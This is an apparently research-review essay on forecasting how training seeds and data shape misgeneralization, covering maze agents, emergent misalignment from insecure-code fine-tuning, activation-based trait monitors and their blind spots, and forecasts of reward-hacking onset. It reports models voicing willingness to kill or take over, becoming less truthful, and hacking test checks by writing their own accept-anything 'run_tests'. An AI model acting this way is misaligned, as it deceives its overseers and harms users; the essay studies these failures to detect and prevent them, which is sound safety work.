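Langosco and colleagues' coin agents behaved alike across seeds, and so did the agents they trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the maze agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they reliably chose the gem. They seemed to have learned to follow colour rather than shape.

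In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents and found a different explanation. They used smaller mazes without dead ends and gave the lines and gems exactly the same colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 at a time and change only the seed. The seed determined both the initial weights and the training mazes.

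They tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took about 96, so they could distinguish a change of goal from a loss of skill. Agents also stepped on an invisible object by accident in about 20% of mazes, so choosing an object 80% of the time counted as a full preference.

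Most agents again preferred the gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line instead, while others still preferred the gem. Some seeds therefore seemed to produce agents that followed shape, and others agents that followed colour.

The likely cause is that the network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either of those grids. In the green grid, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training. In the red grid, the yellow gem is as bright as the yellow line, but the green line is not. Both grids work equally well in training, so which one a run relies on is arbitrary.

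To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variance in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Reliance on one grid therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour or shape. A forecaster trying to predict "colour or shape" would have had the wrong hypotheses about the agents' goals.

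Some seeds produced very unusual agents. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. With so many agents and 11 pairs of objects, a search for oddities was bound to find some. But each preference was measured over 1,000 mazes, so measurement noise can't explain the strong preferences.

Such rare outcomes are very hard to forecast. If an outcome occurs in one run out of 500, a sample of 100 runs has only an 18% chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance requires about 1,500 runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether developers of advanced AI should look for signs of outliers early in training, but they tested only finished agents, so they detected goals rather than forecasting them.

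### Predicting preferences from the training pipeline

Brown and Young forecast the outcome using only the sequence of goals an agent had trained on. Their agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then trained on a second object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that had never been part of a goal.

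Training never required an agent to choose between two rewarded objects, so its choices might have been inconsistent. Brown and Young checked by giving each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The probability that the agent chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object 89.7% of the time. A forecaster can therefore try to predict one set of preferences for each agent instead of 276 unrelated choices.

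Agents often continued to value the colour and shape of their first goal after training on a second, even if the second goal had neither. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more, but the second goal's new feature gained less value than it would have otherwise.

To predict these effects, Brown and Young developed the latent policy gradient method, which simulates training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. The value of an object is

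v = φ · Sw,

where φ lists its colour and shape, w holds the ten numbers, and S is a matrix. S controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. The predicted probability that an agent goes for its training goal when no other object is present is e^v / (1 + e^v).

The simulation adjusts w in small steps to raise this probability, with a term of strength τ that keeps the choice from becoming certain. When there is no distracting object, the adjustment stops once the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If training continues to that point, the result is

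w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ,

where w₀ is the value of w before that stage. The final w from one stage is the starting point for the next.

Suppose that 1/τ is 2, every feature starts at 0, and training on one feature does not affect others. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A red diamond then already has a value of 1 because it is red, so training on it adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to diamond. The cross keeps its value of 1. The agent would now choose a black cross over a black diamond, although its latest goal was a diamond. If the two stages were reversed, it would choose the diamond.

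The full method has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. The table compares it with simpler predictors. The error is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones and is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Predictor | Error on held-out pipelines | Error on two-stage pipelines after fitting to one-stage pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
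| Same method, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same method, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The last column shows the harder test, because the method had to predict the effect of a second stage without being fitted to any examples of one. An agent's earlier goals clearly matter, but their order adds little to the predictions on average. When fitted to all the data, the method identified the preferred object in 79% to 88% of clear cases, depending on how Brown and Young treated episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

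They trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that having many similar pipelines serves much the same purpose as repeating seeds, since colours like red and blue each occupy one colour grid. Similar pipelines can show the typical effect of training, but not how much agents from the same pipeline would differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that such agents could differ a lot. The method had an error of 0.151, compared with 0.092 for scores fitted directly to each agent's choices on the same data. Some of that gap may be due to the seed.

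Their agents also followed shape more than colour, so the colour-grid explanation from the other maze doesn't apply to every environment. A method fitted to one kind of environment may need refitting for another.

Changing the training method can make it more predictable that an agent will learn the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied methods that search for levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less reward than the best possible agent would. An agent that pursues a proxy goal has high regret wherever the proxy and the true goal conflict, so it trains on more of those levels. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum must do nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available levels. Existing methods of this kind only approximate that ideal, and some agents trained with them still pursued the proxy.

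### Emergent misalignment

The closest equivalent in language models is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model's output then included statements that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world.

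Examples of insecure code are also consistent with more than one rule. A model trained on them can learn to write insecure code or to harm and deceive people in general. The second rule need not involve a fixed goal, and "misaligned" covers many kinds of behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently, so a forecast of the overall rate is of little use for predicting what a model will do.

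Small details of the training data can also affect the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. Most of this effect came from differences in response length, and it disappeared once the researchers made the lengths comparable. A predictor could rely on such an artefact and fail on the next dataset.

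### Misalignment can appear after the model has learned its task

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code with two seeds, and did the same with secure code to measure the effect of fine-tuning itself. The models completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another language model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for alignment. A run counted as misaligned if it scored significantly lower than the matching run on secure code.

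Two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds, three others with only one, and the remaining seven with neither. The significance cutoff exaggerates the difference between seeds for the three models with mixed results. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points below its secure counterpart with one seed and 2.06 points below with the other, and only the second gap was significant. For Qwen3-235B, a gap of 1.02 points was significant. In at least some cases, the seed may have changed the degree of misalignment rather than the strategy.

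The gap was larger with seed 200 in all five models. If the seeds had no common effect, the same seed would give the larger gap in all five models one time in 16, so this could easily be a coincidence. It could also be that the seed gave every model the same order of examples and that this order mattered.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved about eight checkpoints from each run, roughly one every five steps, and tested them for alignment and for the ability to write insecure code. For each misaligned run, they then found the last checkpoint with no significant misalignment.

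| Last safe step out of 40 | Share of task learned by then | Model | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93.3% | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 |
| 8 | 100% | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 |
| 12 | 75.1% | Qwen3-235B | 200 |
| 24 | 96.6% | Qwen3-235B | 100 |
| 28 | 87.2% | Llama-3.1-70B | 200 |
| 32 | 100% | Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 |
| 36 | 98.5% | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, using an earlier checkpoint would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

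This method detects misalignment but does not forecast it. A developer learns which checkpoint was the last safe one only after a later one fails the test, which is enough if the developer can go back. A persistence forecast at the last safe checkpoint would have predicted that the model would stay safe, and it would have been wrong in all seven runs. A developer also can't reuse a stopping point from another seed, because Qwen3-235B was still safe at step 24 with one seed, but its last safe checkpoint with the other was at step 12.

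Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether the models became less truthful, using questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Truthfulness declined in 13 runs, and in 11 of them the model had learned nearly all of the task first. In the other two, one run each of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Llama-3.1-70B, truthfulness declined when the model had learned less than 6% of the task, so stopping early could not help. With the other seed, both models learned the task before becoming less truthful. The seed can therefore affect whether early stopping works, and Schreiber and Goldstein leave open what determines this.

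The result also depends on the subject of the training data. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned by the sentence-completion test, on average after learning 39% of the task. No checkpoint was both aligned and at 90% of task performance. This is partly because the test includes questions about safety and harm, so bad medical advice is close to what it measures.

### Estimating the risk before fine-tuning

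Some of the risk is predictable before a run begins. Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, model size had a correlation of 0.67 with the severity of misalignment after training on insecure code, accounting for 45% of the variance. Models with more than 200 billion parameters produced most of that correlation. For training on medical advice, the correlation was 0.90.

In experiments with synthetic data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spread further to other subjects when the original model was better at the task. This may be because a model uses the same internal computations for a familiar task in every subject, so changing them in one subject changes them in the others. In a related result, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that if a model has similar activations for the training and test prompts, fine-tuning tends to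 shift both in similar directions.

These measures could help a developer decide which runs to watch, but they can't show which of two runs that differ only in seed will go wrong.

### Measuring traits inside the model

Testing every checkpoint with hundreds of questions takes a lot of compute. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal in the model's activations that would take less compute to check. They measured seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

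Before fine-tuning, they gave the model instructions that expressed a trait and others that contradicted it, followed by the same 30 questions. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the average activations in the two cases, the direction for that trait is

d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.

Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations in the same layer. The change in the trait by checkpoint k is

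Δs = (h⁽ᵏ⁾ − h⁽⁰⁾) · d,

where h⁽⁰⁾ is the average before fine-tuning. This gives seven numbers for each checkpoint. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates what share of the model's answers would be misaligned. Nghiem and colleagues call a checkpoint dangerous if the actual share, with GPT-4o as the judge, is above 6%.

They fitted a separate monitor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using four fine-tuning datasets. They then tested the monitors on three new datasets, with three seeds for each. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

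| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Change along one "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Seven directions in which activations vary most | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
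| Overall size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The choice of traits helped. Predictors using seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and those using seven random directions missed 43.9%. The type of predictor also mattered. A linear predictor using the seven alignment traits, in place of the random forest, missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 21.1% of the safe ones.

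The monitor also had to distinguish harmful training from fine-tuning in general. Nghiem and colleagues trained some models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and others on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, training on the safe answers changed the traits 72% as much as training on the dangerous ones, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. The pattern of changes across the seven traits therefore carries information beyond their overall size.

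Despite its low error rates, the monitor gives little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps and the median was zero. The monitor therefore detects danger rather than forecasting it, and Nghiem and colleagues recommend it mainly as a way to decide when to run full behavioural tests, because it takes little compute. But all five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so a few of the monitor's apparent errors were early warnings.

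Nghiem and colleagues used three seeds for each model and dataset as repetitions, but they did not test whether the monitor could distinguish runs that used the same data but ended differently. Much of the monitor's accuracy could come from recognizing which datasets cause harm and how far training has progressed.

A monitor may also fail outside the conditions used to fit it. A random forest fitted to the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Refitting it with runs of that model reduced the misses to 16.4%. Monitors fitted to initially well-behaved models also failed on models that were misaligned before fine-tuning, and refitting did not fully solve this.

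### Forecasting the onset of reward hacking

Reward hacking can also spread during training. A model being trained to write working programs may earn the reward by cheating on the tests, and reinforcement learning then makes the cheating more common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts the onset of reward hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers are hacks.

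The study used 325 training runs of Qwen models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion weights on programming problems. In most of these runs, the instructions told the model that a function named "run_tests" would check its program but didn't show the function. The model could hack the check by writing its own version that accepted anything. A higher rate of hacking before training did not always lead to an earlier onset, and onset varied even between runs with the same starting model, order of problems and settings such as the learning rate.

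SimHack keeps three probabilities for each problem: that the model solves it, hacks it or does something else. In simplified form, each training step updates them by the rule

S(t+1) ∝ α(B) × S(t) + β(B),

where S(t) holds the current probabilities and B is the latest batch of simulated answers. The α term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and the β term adds changes that success on some problems causes in others. Random sampling of the answers makes each simulated run different, so repeated simulations give a range of likely onset times.

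Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and tested it on eight new recipes for the larger one, with ten seeds each. Its prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Predicting the median of five real runs of a recipe from the other five gave an error of 23.5%. The simulator was probably more accurate because five runs are too few to average out differences between seeds. It also ranked the recipes well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual onset. The researchers used the simulator to help choose four problem orders, which delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders.

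SimHack forecasts timing before the run begins. The only checkpoint it uses from that run is the starting model, whose answers it samples. It can show that one recipe is riskier than another, but it gives the same forecast distribution for every seed of a recipe. A developer could in principle make the forecast specific to one run by restarting the simulation from probabilities measured partway through that run, but Deng and colleagues did not try this.

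EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, does use a run's own checkpoints. Early in training, a hack may be so rare that ordinary sampling never finds it. So EleutherAI fine-tunes a copy of the model on hacks and has the copy write the opening of a line of reasoning, which the original model then continues. This makes hacks more common in the sample. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each result by p/q, where p is the original model's probability of writing that opening and q is the copy's.

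Early in training, the corrected estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, so a developer can't use them to predict how often a model will hack. They could still help forecast which hacks a run will adopt if they rise sooner for those hacks than for others.

Other monitors detect reward hacking but don't forecast it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a monitor that examines three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps in a run. It dates the onset of hacking to the earliest suspicious step that later steps support, so it can identify the onset only in hindsight. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of a hack often appear in a model's activations before they appear in its final output, but this is early only within a single answer, not within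 the training run.

### Do misaligned models share a region of weight space?

The weight measurements closest to the basin question come from work on emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein describe an experiment by Fierro and Roger, who compared the direction of a model's weight changes during fine-tuning with a direction associated with misalignment. This similarity could reveal misalignment during training without test questions, but the evidence is limited to models with 7 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite evidence from models with 7 to 8 billion weights that different kinds of harmful fine-tuning change the weights within a shared subspace, a small set of directions.

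Misaligned models may also share some internal parts. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers ranked attention heads by their connection to misalignment in separately fine-tuned models. Three of the top five positions were the same in every model. Heads in the same position can do different things in different models, so the researchers tested their function separately.

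Two models can move in similar directions or share a set of heads and still have a loss barrier between them, so neither similarity shows that they are in the same basin. Juneja and colleagues could link basins to heuristics because they had many runs with the same data and different outcomes, and measured the loss between them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had such runs for their maze agents, but did not measure the barriers between the agents.

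## What would an early forecast from basins need in order to work?

A forecast from basins needs finished runs whose strategies are already known, because sharing a basin shows only that two runs are alike. A complete procedure would have five steps:

1. Train several reference runs to the end and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Sort the finished runs into clusters by the convexity gaps between them.
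3. Test a few runs from each cluster on a diagnostic set to find out how that cluster generalizes.
4. Partway through a new run, measure the convexity gaps between its checkpoint and the references' checkpoints from the same step.
5. Forecast the strategy of the cluster to which the new run is best connected.

Juneja and colleagues carried out the first three steps but never forecast the strategy of a new run.

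The procedure can't work at the very start of fine-tuning, because the runs have to move apart before there can be much of a barrier between them. Nobody has measured how soon the gaps become informative.

### A developer with only one run has no references

A company that trains a large model once has nothing to compare it with. Smaller models can't serve as references, because two networks can be mixed only if they have the same number of weights in the same arrangement.

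Small models may be a poor guide to how much the seed matters in larger ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of language models trained with different seeds. After a short initial phase, the predictions became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and smaller ones never did. A developer who relied on small models might therefore overestimate how much large models vary across seeds, although generalization strategies may not follow the same pattern as next-word predictions.

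Separately pretrained models of the same size are poor references too, because they usually have a barrier between them unless someone has aligned their weights, as Yao and colleagues point out.

The developer could instead train several copies of an early checkpoint of the large run to completion. If the copies start 20% of the way through, each one takes 80% of a full run's compute, so ten reference runs take as much compute as eight full runs. Few developers could afford this for their largest model.

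Fine-tuning is a more realistic use, because a developer can fine-tune one pretrained model many times, but a handful of runs may still not be enough. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, two of the three seeds reached an accuracy near 76% and the third reached 68.7%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between seeds ran from 2.3 to 27.7 percentage points. Three reference runs would give equally little information about how many clusters exist.

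### Training the references costs more than comparing them

Juneja and colleagues used 114 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) to compare 100 runs with one another. If they measured each of the 4,950 pairs once, each pair took about 83 seconds. At that rate, comparing one new run with ten references would take about 14 minutes per checkpoint, or 2.3 hours for ten checkpoints.

Most of the compute would go to training the reference networks. Fine-tuning 100 networks on QQP took about 500 GPU-hours, or about five each, so ten references would take about 50.

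Ten randomly chosen reference runs might also all come from the same cluster. If 12% of runs belong to the smaller cluster, as on MNLI, the chance that ten runs include none of them is 0.88¹⁰, or 28%. A developer would have to train 24 runs for a 95% chance of getting at least one from the smaller cluster, which would take about 120 GPU-hours at the QQP rate. Using that much compute makes sense only for someone who plans many more runs of the same kind.

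### Rare strategies produce many false alarms

Suppose a detector flags 90% of the runs that will end in the smaller cluster (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the others (its specificity). If 12% of runs end in the smaller cluster, the expected results for 1,000 runs are as follows.

| Final cluster | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Larger | 88 | 792 | 880 |
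| Total | 196 | 804 | 1,000 |

Only 108 of the 196 alarms (about 55%) are right. The detector's overall accuracy is 90%, barely better than the 88% it would get by always predicting the larger cluster. Its specificity would have to be 98.6% for nine out of ten alarms to be right.

Such a detector could still be useful if restarting a run takes little compute. Only 1.5% of the runs that pass end in the smaller cluster, compared with 12% without screening, but the detector also stops 88 good runs for every 108 bad ones. If a strategy appeared in only one run in 500, as with the oddest of the maze agents, fewer than 2% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

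These figures concern clusters rather than strategies, so even a perfect forecast of the cluster would fail to identify any MNLI networks in the larger cluster that relied on word overlap.

### Low-rank fine-tuning may remove the barriers

Clear clusters were already missing from the RoBERTa runs and from the BERT runs whose classifier head was trained first. They may also be missing from many fine-tuned language models, because developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

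W = W₀ + BA.

B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so together they have few weights. If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank (the width of B) is 16, training changes about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen models with up to 4 billion weights. They trained separate models for mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual questions and safety, for up to five times as long as it took to reach the lowest validation loss. The average barrier between these models grew with training but stayed below 0.35. Their explanation is that LoRA's low rank keeps the models in the pretrained model's basin.

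If the loss is the usual one per token, a barrier of 0.35 means that the mixture gives each correct token about 30% less probability on average than the endpoints do, which is not negligible. But these models had learned entirely different tasks. If a mathematics model and a safety model have only a moderate barrier between them, two models that differ in a single heuristic may have none. Kozodoi and colleagues didn't test this, because they compared models trained on different tasks rather than models trained with different seeds. They also used only one model family and one rank.

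*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compared two seeds by fine-tuning a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics with LoRA. The two weight updates pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity was between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate (1 would mean the same direction). Yet the loss rose by only 0.004 at the midpoint between the two runs. The distance between the runs would therefore suggest that they are in different basins, while the low barrier would suggest that they share one.

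However, Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, found distinct barriers between separately trained LoRA solutions for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. The difference may come from what each group mixed. Nikolich and colleagues mixed the finished corrections, which gives a midpoint of

½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂).

Dold and colleagues mixed A and B separately and then multiplied them, which gives

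¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

The second midpoint contains only a quarter of each run's own correction, plus two cross terms that neither run learned. It can produce a barrier even between identical networks. For example, reversing the sign of every number in both A and B leaves their product unchanged, but halfway between the original and reversed versions, A and B are both zero and the fine-tuning disappears. The two groups also used different models and tasks, so this may not be the whole explanation, but a forecaster should still mix the finished corrections rather than A and B separately.

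The choice of loss also matters. Nikolich and colleagues used a loss based on how much probability a model gave to the correct final answer immediately after the question. Models trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, had the highest accuracy but also by far the highest loss, partly because they write out long reasoning before answering. A barrier in this loss can therefore reflect a difference in writing style.

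In some setups, every run may generalize the same way, in which case basins can't improve the forecast. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes an attempt to steer fine-tuning on one narrow task toward other solutions by changing the learning schedule. It found no strong case of a run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

### A diagnostic set is simpler when one exists

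Running a diagnostic set on the same checkpoint is the obvious alternative, and it measures the strategy directly without any references. A set of 1,000 examples takes 1,000 answers. Comparing the checkpoint with ten references takes about 46,000, because it means testing nine mixtures per reference on 512 examples each.

Basins could help when nobody has thought of the right diagnostic set. The two QQP clusters hardly differed on rearranged questions, so there is some other difference to look for. For classifiers, one could collect many unlabelled question pairs and pick out those on which models in the same cluster agree but the two clusters disagree.

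Language models produce free text, so the search is harder. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods for describing how two models' answers to the same prompts differ. Both detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice promoted harmful actions, although this showed in only 3.4% of the comparisons. Neither detected that another model had been trained to assume its user was female, because the assumption almost never appeared in its answers to the 1,000 prompts.

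Such a search also needs protection against chance findings. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) have one language model propose a difference between two models after reading about 20 pairs of their answers. Another model scores answers to new prompts without labels showing which model wrote them, and a statistical correction limits false discoveries to about 5%. They tested the method on a model secretly instructed to adopt one of 36 personas, and the method identified each persona in all four trials. A difference between seeds could be much subtler than a persona. To apply the method to basins, one would keep only differences that appear between clusters and not within them.

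If the search succeeds, the developer has a new diagnostic set and can run it directly on later checkpoints. Basins then improve the forecast only if a run's basin settles before its behaviour does. Whether this happens is the central uncertainty, and no experiment has compared when the two settle.

### Forecasts from the training data

Another competing method is to ask a model how fine-tuning would change it. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time, such as cooperation, and measured how 23 other traits changed. They compared several ways to predict those changes.

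| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Up to about 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, about itself | 0.23 |

The rows do not all cover the same runs, but the gap between experiments and opinions is large.

A 2026 proposal is to train the model itself to predict how fine-tuning will change its answers. Researchers fine-tune copies of a model on many small datasets and record how each copy answers questions on other subjects. They then show the original model a few examples from a dataset and train it to give the answers that the fine-tuned copy gave. In early experiments, this method beat simpler predictions for a model with 4 billion weights but not for one with half a billion. A person could probably have guessed the changes it predicted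 successfully, such as bad advice spreading from one subject to another, so the method is untested on surprising generalization.

One can also look for warning signs in the data and the untrained model together. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that took 449 seconds on one model, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. In one test on a larger model, the method correctly predicted that a hidden behaviour would appear but greatly underestimated how often, giving a rate of 23.2% when the actual rate was 63.4%.

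All these forecasts are the same for every seed. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) gives an idea of how much that leaves out. It examines which problems language models get better at during reinforcement learning, and found that the improvement shared between runs accounted for 28% to 36% of the variance in a single run. A forecast that ignores the individual run could therefore have a correlation of at most 0.53 to 0.60 with that run's results, the square roots of those shares. The runs differed in more than their seeds, so the limit for a fixed recipe may be higher.

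### A decisive test

BERT on MNLI would be the best place to start, because it has the clearest clusters and a good diagnostic set. Researchers could fine-tune 300 copies with new seeds and save checkpoints at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of training. They would use 100 runs as references and test on the other 200. If 12% of runs again end in the smaller cluster, the test set will contain about 24 of them, just enough for a rough estimate. If the method caught 22 of the 24, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 73% to 99%.

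The researchers would cluster the finished references, choose five from each of the two clusters, and compare these ten with the other 290 runs at all five checkpoints. At 83 seconds a pair, the comparisons would take about 334 GPU-hours and the clustering another 114. Training would add about 1,500 GPU-hours if an MNLI run takes as many GPU-hours as a QQP run.

The target should be the final strategy itself, for example whether a run scores below 16% on the lexical-overlap cases, roughly the highest score in the original smaller cluster. Each method would give a probability pᵢ for each run i, and yᵢ would be 1 if the run did score below 16% and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is the average squared error,

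(1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and lower is better. If 12% of runs fall below the cutoff, a constant forecast of 12% scores 0.106. All the rules for turning measurements into probabilities should come from the 100 references, before anyone looks at how the other runs ended.

The basin forecast would compete with these baselines:

| Baseline | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Share of references below 16% | It gives every run the same forecast, as methods based only on the data do |
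| Lexical-overlap score at the same checkpoint | A diagnostic set may be enough |
| Ordinary accuracy at the same checkpoint | The clusters may only separate better networks from worse ones |
| Euclidean distance from the same ten references | Barriers may add nothing to distance |
| Monin's training statistics | They need no comparison with other runs at each checkpoint |

Training several copies of some checkpoints to the end would also show how far the best method is from the highest accuracy any forecast could reach.

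A second experiment should use a task on which early behaviour is uninformative, such as question formation. Researchers could copy one of the small grammar networks after its training loss levels off but while it still scores 0% on the diagnostic set, then train each copy on the data in a different order. The shared early training would make barriers between the copies easier to interpret. If the copies learned different rules, researchers could check whether barriers appeared before the diagnostic scores diverged.

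For language models, a natural candidate is Qwen3-30B-Base, which Schreiber and Goldstein found misaligned with one seed but not with the other. The test would need many more seeds and a further baseline from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and measured how often the same behaviour appeared on others. The two rates followed

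Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, for example, a rate of 84% on the trained subject implies 50% on the other, and a rate of 50% implies 31%. Longer training mostly moved models along the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model from the other four, the line typically explained 67% of the variance for unsafe answers and 94% for flattery. A basin would be useful here only if it explained why some runs lie off the line.

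The idea would be supported if, by 20% of training, the basin forecast had a clearly lower Brier score than every baseline on the held-out BERT runs, and if adding it to the lexical-overlap score gave better predictions than that score alone. Barriers that separated the grammar networks while they all still scored 0% would be even stronger evidence, because nobody could have made that forecast from a behavioural test. The idea would fail if distance or ordinary accuracy predicted the outcome equally well, or if the barriers appeared only after the behaviour had changed. If the 300 new BERT runs formed no clusters, the original result would be in doubt.
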